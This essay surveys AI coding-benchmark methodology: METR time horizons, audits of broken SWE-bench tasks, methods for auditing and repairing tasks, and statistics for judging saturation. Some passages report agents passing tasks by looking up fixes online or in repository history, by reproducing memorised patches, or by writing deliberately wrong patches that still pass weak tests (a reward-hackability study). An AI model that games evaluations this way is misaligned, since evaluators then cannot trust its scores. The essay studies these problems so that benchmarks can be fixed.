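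Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to test how the relationship between human time and difficulty changes along the scale. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced this straight line with a curve that could bend but never go down, and used the same curve for all the AIs. Their fuller version, an item response model, also gave each task its own difficulty, which could lie above or below the curve. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task groups and predicted the results on them. Their curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

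The curve that converts human time to AI difficulty is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so a 25-minute task in METR's set was barely harder for the AIs than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could matter for SWE-bench Verified, where annotators estimated that 455 of the 500 tasks take under an hour. If the flat stretch also existed there, the time estimates would be little help in telling which of these tasks are harder for a model. It might not, because METR's tasks vary in kind, while the SWE-bench tasks are all repairs to existing code.

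The finding does not undermine METR's ranking of models. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item response model, and the results almost exactly matched METR's horizons. The horizons seem to be a good measure of ability even where the number of minutes is misleading.

Their data also show that an AI that solves a task once will usually solve it again. If runs of the same AI on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A designer with a fixed budget therefore learns more from extra tasks than from extra runs.

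The time a task takes humans doesn't fully capture its difficulty, partly because of what Kwa and colleagues call "messiness". They checked the longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Each additional feature lowered success by roughly 8% relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. The average task had 3.2 of the features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Time horizons measured on these tasks may therefore overstate how well AI would do on ordinary work of the same length.

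### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the results without that assumption. It accounts for three weaknesses in the human data: METR ignores failed attempts, many tasks have only a few successful attempts, and some have none, so the times for those tasks are estimates.

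The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 60-minute horizon could really be 26 or 138 minutes.

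An error that changes every human time by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, and the line on the logarithmic plot would move up without getting steeper. An error that differs between short and long tasks is more serious because it can change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be.

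Estimated task times might distort the measured growth rate if they are less accurate for some tasks than for others. When Kwa and colleagues used annotators' estimates instead of measured times on SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the annotators underestimated the time needed for the easiest tasks in particular, which would make weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too fast.

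If an engineer gives up on a task after five hours, finishing it would presumably have taken that engineer longer, so leaving out the failed attempt makes the task look too short. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Random error has the opposite effect on the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably the ones whose times are most exaggerated. Barry's rough correction for this lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. Nobody knows whether these two biases cancel out.

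A designer can reduce these problems by publishing every attempt, including failures, along with the experience of the person who made it. Human completion times seem good enough to sort tasks into wide bands, such as minutes, hours and days. Within a band, the models' results are probably a better guide to difficulty once enough models have tried the tasks.

### The limits that METR describes

Thomas Kwa, first author on the original study, wrote *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* for METR in January 2026 because many readers were taking the numbers too literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa did not know whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of its predecessor. METR's revised set of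 tasks narrowed the interval, but the upper end was still 2.3 times the estimate.

Barry's note shows how sensitive the results are to changes in the data for a model near the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell to 9 hours even though the model's results had improved. The original curve was unusually flat because the formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks and the model had a few. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. In a separate test, Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the set, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from removing five research tasks on which the model had scored highly.

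Horizons at higher success rates are even less certain. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models. Since the two analyses disagree about the direction of the error, a published 80% horizon is weak evidence of what a model can do reliably. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

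A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because a 50% success rate is useless for work that must be right almost every time and is hard to check.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than on software tasks. For SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and the models' success, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Kwa had no explanation for this.

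Kwa still stands by the growth rate, a doubling every six to seven months over the long run, but predicting from it is harder. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that the link between human time and difficulty could change again beyond the longest task, which takes about 30 hours. The last model on METR's original plot is Claude Mythos, from May 2026. By then the set had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses newer tasks.

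## Telling a hard task from a broken one

When no model solves a task, a difficulty estimate based on model results will rank it among the hardest in the set, even if the task is impossible. As models improve, a larger share of the unsolved tasks is likely to be broken.

### Why broken tasks gather among the failures

Suppose that 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible and the other 475 are sound. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails about 237 of them and all 25 impossible ones, so impossible tasks make up 9.5% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 24 of them and the same 25 impossible ones, so impossible tasks make up 51% of its failures.

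In general, with B impossible tasks, G sound tasks and a share s of the sound tasks solved, the broken share of the failures is B/(B + (1 − s)G). For B = 25 and G = 475:

| Sound tasks solved | Score on all 500 tasks | Average number of failures | Broken share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 262.5 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 120.0 | 20.8% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 48.8 | 51.3% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 29.8 | 84.0% |

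Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, so a flaw rate of 5% is not pessimistic. It considered that rate low, reasoning that project maintainers had accepted every fix and three annotators had checked every task.

The effect is most dangerous when designers build a harder set from the tasks that the best models fail. If they kept only the tasks that the 95% model failed, about half of the new set would be impossible, compared with one task in twenty in the original. Models would score badly, and the designers might take this as proof that they had succeeded in building a harder set.

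### What three reviews found

The 2024 screening that produced SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove such tasks. Three developers reviewed each task and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings for each problem and removed every task with a 2 or a 3 for either. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks were too vague and 61.1% had unfair tests. Counting other faults as well, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks and drew its final 500 from the rest.

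One rejected task, scikit-learn-14520, starts from a complaint that a function ignores its `copy` setting. To pass the hidden test, a solution must print a warning that the setting is deprecated, using the exact wording that contributors agreed on in a discussion the solver cannot see.

OpenAI accepted that using each task's worst rating would discard some sound tasks. But the screening seems to have removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones. GPT-4o's score more than doubled, and average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length. The main gap in the design was that developers rated only flaws that make good solutions fail. They could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only in a free-text comment.

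By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

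- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce an implementation detail that the issue does not mention. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
- In 18.8%, the tests check extra functions that the issue does not ask for. OpenAI calls these tests wide.
- The remaining 5.1% have various other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. The task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. If a working solution lacks a function with that name, the test file crashes before checking anything.

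In sympy-18199, the tests check for more than the task description covers. The original pull request fixed three separate faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, the benchmark's flaw rate would be 16.4%, still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The 2024 reviewers had approved all 82 flawed tasks. They had to judge tasks mostly by reading them, while the later auditors started from tasks where attempts had failed.

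OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in the same year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests, searched the repository and studied the failures in several independent passes, and a researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They labelled 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

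The audit used four categories of flaw. Overly strict tests are the same as the narrow tests in the earlier audit. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt in a task from the OpenLibrary project. The prompt specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

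### Wrong answers that pass

The February audit could find few false passes, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. A model can pass a task without solving it if it remembers the answer, looks it up, or writes a faulty patch that the tests don't catch.

OpenAI first suspected that models had memorized answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, use a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the detail that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1.

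To search more widely for memorised answers, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given away the solution in the strongest cases. The three models each reproduced a gold patch or exact details of a task. When the prompt identified a task only by its ID, Gemini returned the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

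A matching patch is weak evidence of memory when the fix is short. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for wrong patches that would still pass the tests, without showing it the gold patch. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 matched the gold patch. The model may have remembered them, or the correct fix may have been the shortest way to pass. Line numbers and comments repeated word for word are better evidence, since nobody could work them out from the issue. OpenAI's probes therefore show that contamination exists, but they don't measure how many points it adds to a score.

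An agent with a command line can also find the answer during the test. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at maximum effort. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs, and in 9% it had found it in the repository's stored history, which included changes made after the bug report. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

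Jain then reran the tests with the history removed and almost all internet access blocked. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The GPT models Jain tested generally lost less too, so newer models are not always more affected.

The drop for Opus 4.8 is much smaller than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently pass about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark, but the results are more credible because Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

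Looking things up is a normal part of engineering, but it spoils the score here because the exact answer is available. Any benchmark that reuses old public bugs has this problem. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index for this reason in mid-June 2026, according to The Decoder.

Weak tests are harder to notice because the model may have done nothing suspicious. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code related to the fix that the existing tests did not reach. It then produced "mutants", plausible patches with a subtle mistake that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. The researchers applied the stronger tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, taken from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025.

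The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

Their example shows that some rejections are debatable. In django-10973, the solver must pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. An experienced engineer might add the conversion as a precaution, but the issue doesn't mention passwords of any other type, so a strict auditor could call the new test too wide.

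Yu and colleagues also found that 53 of the 500 new test sets were too closely tied to the gold patch, and corrected them by hand. On the remaining tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15%. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, versus 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, which makes the drop look larger, but there is no sign that the harder benchmark had better tests.

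Estimates of false passes depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches (0.9%) were wrong, while an auditing tool called TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. Rajan's figure is a lower limit because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement and several model reviews judged it wrong.

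### How models score above 70% when 30% of tasks are broken

If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%. Similarly, the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified would limit scores to 83.6% if they were impossible, but Michels and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. It failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible.

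Part of the explanation is that a broken task can be easy to pass. OpenAI's total of broken tasks includes those with low-coverage tests, which let bad solutions through. Low coverage was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' main finding for 4.1%. Excluding those tasks lowers the engineers' total from 34.1% to about 25% and the agents' total from 27.4% to about 23%, so the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%.

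Models can score above that limit by looking up answers. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% when it could search for the fix and 73.0% when it could not. The lower score is below the limit, but to reach it without passing any unfair tasks, Opus would have had to solve at least 95% of the tasks whose tests were fair or loose. It more likely passed some unfair tasks too.

The model could have passed by guessing correctly. OpenAI concedes that some models might create a function called `get_annotation`. A model trained on much of a project's code will often produce the names its programmers would have chosen, and one trained on a later version of the library may reproduce the exact name. Such a flaw therefore makes passing less likely but not impossible. This kind of guessing is hard to separate from contamination, because Django's public release notes mention `edit_only`, and a model can pick up the name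 there without having seen the benchmark task.

Memorised patches probably explain less on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI probed SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, it found fewer cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. But memorisation may matter more for later models. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI, on its launch page for GPT-5.5 two months later, acknowledged evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro.

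Auditors may also have counted too many tasks as broken. The engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious, and they could see the tests and the gold patch. Knowing which details the tests checked may have led them to underestimate how many a good engineer would have worked out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition, keeps 642 of the 731 tasks, so its developers considered only 89 not worth repairing. Rajan reports, though, that the repair changed or removed 480 tasks. OpenAI's 30% therefore looks too high as an estimate of impossible tasks and too low as a count of tasks with any defect. The engineers never reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, and some of those probably had loose tests that nobody noticed because models were passing them.

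The evidence is strongest for loose tests and looked-up fixes. How much guessing and over-counting contribute is unknown because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its label for each task. With the labels, researchers could run models on the strict-test tasks in a sealed environment and give the same tasks to engineers who had seen neither the tests nor the fix. If the engineers passed, that would mean the auditors had been too harsh. If only the models passed, they would probably be relying on knowledge of the project's later code.

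### How to audit a task

An audit for broken tasks should start with those that every model fails, especially when they all fail in the same way. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) identified three SWE-bench tasks that eight agents all failed for the same reason, and the maintainers confirmed a bug in each. On one of them, every agent passed all the tests, but the grader still recorded a failure. The audit should also include a random sample of solved tasks, because checking only failures would miss incorrect solutions that the grader accepted.

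For each task, an auditor can work through four checks.

1. Run known answers through the grader. The gold patch must pass every time, and the untouched code must fail. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues also require an inert change, one that does nothing useful, to score zero. Nearly half of their tasks come with further patches that the grader must classify correctly: different but valid solutions, lazy ones, and ones designed to fool it. This check has to take place on the machines that will run the benchmark. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the ones it has validated on its own systems.
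2. Write down what a solution must do, using only the request and the repository, before reading the tests. *SpecGuard* (2026) automates this step. One AI agent turns the request into a formal specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests into the same language, and a proof checker looks for a contradiction. The result is only as good as the two translations.
3. Compare the list with the tests in both directions. An extra requirement in the tests can cause false failures, and a missing one can cause false passes.
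4. Read several failed and several successful attempts. An incomplete solution is not always the solver's fault. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tells auditors to find out whether the request asked for the missing part or only the tests did. In successful attempts, the auditor should look for copied fixes and for patches written to suit particular tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also has labels for passing runs in which the agent changed too much or left an ambiguity unresolved.

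If the task comes from a public repository, the auditor should also repeat some runs with the project's history hidden and its website blocked. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that restores the history only for grading, but warns that the setup's protections may be incomplete.

### What human and model reviewers miss

Human reviewers are expensive and can overlook mismatches between files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models to compare the instructions, reference solutions and graders of two scientific benchmarks. In one, the models found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible. In the other, they found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified. A full audit of 50 complex tasks cost less than $15.

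Models seem weaker at noticing what a test leaves out. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers named low coverage as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did, and more often found several faults in one task.

Models are also unreliable when they repair tests. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected a correct solution. When a judge model claimed that a new test blocked a particular wrong patch, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. Only one of the seven tasks that the judge reported as repaired had been repaired. These samples are small and come from one family of models, but the remedy takes little effort. Every new test should be run on the gold patch, which must pass, and on the wrong patch, which must fail.

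A sensible division of labour is to let models read every task, let people decide whether a requirement is fair, and settle everything else by running code.

### Keep, repair or drop

An auditor should keep a task, even if no model has solved it, as long as the tests judge the known answers correctly and the solver can find a source for every requirement in the tests.

A task is worth repairing if the auditor can make it fair without removing what made it hard. For pylint-4551, the tests could check the finished diagram instead of importing `get_annotation`. For sympy-18199, the auditor could delete the tests for the two faults that the description doesn't mention, or add those faults to the description, which would make the task larger but still fair. Loose tests need extra checks that accept more than one valid design.

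The scikit-learn task is a better candidate for dropping, because a fair description would have to include the exact text of the warning, and most of the work would then be copying it. An auditor should also drop a task when its tests have little to do with the request, or when solvers can reach the published fix and there is no practical way to stop them.

After a task is repaired, someone who has not seen the tests or the gold patch should solve it from the new description. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used this method, which it calls blind re-implementation, to check its repairs. The work took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about 33 minutes for each task in the original public set. Even so, Rajan later found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

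The auditor should then regrade old runs with the new tests and publish the decision on each task and the reason for it. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with such a record and a separate score for the cleanest tasks.

Repairing SWE-Bench Pro also showed that few of its tasks are still hard for current models. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired edition, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored only 40.0% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, solves 94.9%.

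## Deciding when a benchmark is used up

A benchmark can stop being useful long before models solve all its tasks. Once the leading scores differ by less than the error in each score, their order is only weak evidence of which model is better.

### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those its designers could have chosen, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for this sampling error. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 76.5% to 83.5%.

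The difference between two such scores has a larger error, about 2.5 points (√2 × 1.8). Someone who compares only the totals should therefore ignore any lead under about 5 points.

Comparing the models task by task makes smaller leads detectable. If the sample happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't show which is better, so only the disagreements count. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one. With d disagreements, one model has to solve about 1.96 × √d more of these tasks than the other for the lead to be significant at the 5% level.

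*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with adjacent ranks near the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard typically disagree on 61 of the 500 tasks, meaning that only one of the two solves the task. With that many disagreements, the better agent needs a lead of about 15 tasks, or 3 points instead of 5, for the difference to be statistically significant, but the typical lead is one task.

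Outsiders often have only each model's total score, not its results on each task. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and suggests a rule of thumb that works from totals alone. The standard error of the difference between two models, compared task by task, is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 80% on 500 tasks, the lead would have to be about 3.5 points to be distinguishable from noise.

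These formulas treat the tasks as independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Because so much of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, an error of 1.8 points is probably too small when estimating how a model would do on other projects.

### Noise between runs

The same agent also gets different scores on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a single combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and turning the randomness setting down to zero did not reduce the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they estimate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point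 gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

METR's data suggested that adding tasks helps more than adding runs, which holds when measuring one model's ability. But when evaluators compare two similar models, differences in task difficulty mostly cancel out, and Wang found that variation between runs is then usually the larger source of noise. On HumanEval, averaging many runs and comparing task by task lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points, using totals from single runs, to between 2 and 4 points.

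However, repeated runs of the same tasks are no substitute for additional tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, and the LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* shows that treating all 52,104 attempts at them as independent makes the confidence intervals half as wide as they should be.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more).

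The index depends heavily on how the error formula counts test items. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the top-ranked model scores 80% on 500 items and the fifth scores 77%. The formula then uses about 22 items instead of 500, and the index is 0.94, which is very high. With all 500 items, it would be 0.26, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their finding that almost half of the benchmarks are saturated. The index also doesn't account for whether scores are near the limit, so it can't separate saturation from stagnation.

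Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age remained a predictor when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because having more tasks reduces the error in the formula, which lowers the index.

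Benchmarks with hidden test sets were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only 8 of them, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is plausible because hiding the tasks prevents models from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the work. There was also no clear difference between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last somewhat longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

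### A tie with tasks left to solve

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 1 September 2026. They went down the ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. Their test covers all pairs at once, which keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

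In the two years after September 2024, the range of scores in the top ten shrank from 19.2 points to 3.6, and the number of tiers fell from three to one. By then, the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4 points, while a true difference had to be about 6.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The single tier is a borderline result, since 59% of random resamples of the tasks produced two tiers, but no two neighbours differed significantly.

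The agents still had room to improve on the benchmark. No agent in the top ten solved more than 80% of the tasks, but together they solved 91%, so each could have gained more than ten points by solving the tasks that others in the group had solved.

Liu and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard a month earlier and found why the scores were so close. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks, all failed the same 51, and differed on the other 164. In pairs of leading agents, the stronger one typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with 77.4% if their successes had been spread at random. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differed significantly. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and agents scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

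The top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard is an extreme case. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, were too close to rank.

The two studies disagree about the number of tiers. Liu and colleagues divide the top thirty agents into groups of 8, 12 and 10, or into groups of 19 and 11 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Dong and colleagues put 23 of the thirty in the first tier. The boundaries depend on the statistical rule. Agents in the same tier may still differ by an amount too small to detect.

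Broken tasks like those in OpenAI's audits probably explain some of the 51 shared failures, but difficulty seems to matter too. Reviewers had estimated that 33% of the 51 tasks would take over an hour. They expected only 14% to take under 15 minutes, compared with 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved.

Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, about 16 points above the best agent in the analysis by Liu and colleagues, which included no submissions from 2026. Memorised answers may account for part of that lead, but the benchmark could clearly still measure a large improvement. In the terms used by Akhtar and colleagues, the benchmark had stagnated for the older agents but was not yet saturated.

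### Why stronger tests did not settle the order

If faulty tests were obscuring the agents' true ranking, better tests should reveal it. Yu and colleagues found that their stronger tests moved the leading agent from first place to fifth. Dong and colleagues then used the same tests to check how meaningful such a change in rank is.

The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches and reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs of agents that had not been tied. Dong and colleagues then deleted the same share of passes at random, which also reversed about 8 pairs.

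Simple arithmetic explains the match. Suppose two neighbouring agents have about 390 passes each, and every pass has a 17.7% chance of deletion. Each agent would lose about 69 passes, but chance alone would typically make their losses differ by about 11. Since neighbours are usually only one or two tasks apart, their order after the deletion is almost random. Any change of this size will shuffle such a ranking, whether or not it makes the scores more accurate. A fall from first to fifth is therefore weak evidence that the agent is worse than the four now above it.

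The stronger tests improved the comparison between groups, reducing the first tier from 23 agents to five. But the 18 agents that dropped out remained almost completely tied with one another.

Repairing tasks changes the ranking of agents less when their scores are further apart. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958.

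### Choosing a response

| What the results look like | Response |
|---|---|
| Leading models solve nearly every task | Retire the set and collect harder tasks |
| One model wins clearly more of the disagreements, but too few for significance | Add tasks or runs |
| The tests make errors at different rates for different models, and those differences exceed the gaps | Improve the tests and regrade |
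| The models win about equally many disagreements | Publish tiers instead of ranks |
| All leading models fail the same tasks | Check those tasks for faults and keep the sound ones |

Before adding tasks, a designer can estimate how many it would take to separate two models. If the models disagree on d tasks and one leads by g tasks, the benchmark has to grow by a factor of about 3.84 × d/g², assuming that the new tasks resemble the old ones. No number of tasks will separate two models that are equally good. For the leading pairs on SWE-bench Verified that were not exactly level, Liu and colleagues calculate a typical factor of 52, or about 26,000 tasks. About 900 tasks would be enough if one model won 60% of the disagreements. They recommend judging new tasks by whether they produce disagreements that favour one model.

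Deleting the tasks that every model solves makes a benchmark cheaper to run but no more sensitive to differences between models. When Liu and colleagues removed the tasks on which the top twenty models all agreed, the spread of scores among the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but no neighbouring pair differed significantly. Those tasks had not affected the significance tests before they were removed, because McNemar's test counts only tasks that one model in a pair solves and the other fails.

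Harder tasks can make the problem worse if there are fewer of them. Wang argues that difficulty does not make up for having few tasks. Solving a task can be impressive if success was very unlikely, but most attempts at such a task fail and reveal little. On a 20-task set like SWE-Marathon, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 10 points. Collecting harder tasks makes sense when the current ones leave no room for improvement, or when early trials show that the new ones separate the leading models.

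Tiers are more useful with a record of which scaffold each model used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, over three times the spread of the top thirty. Within a tier, a buyer can choose by price. Among the tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Dong and colleagues found median costs from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. For tasks that measure a quantity such as speed, they also propose scoring how good the result is, which can separate models that all pass.

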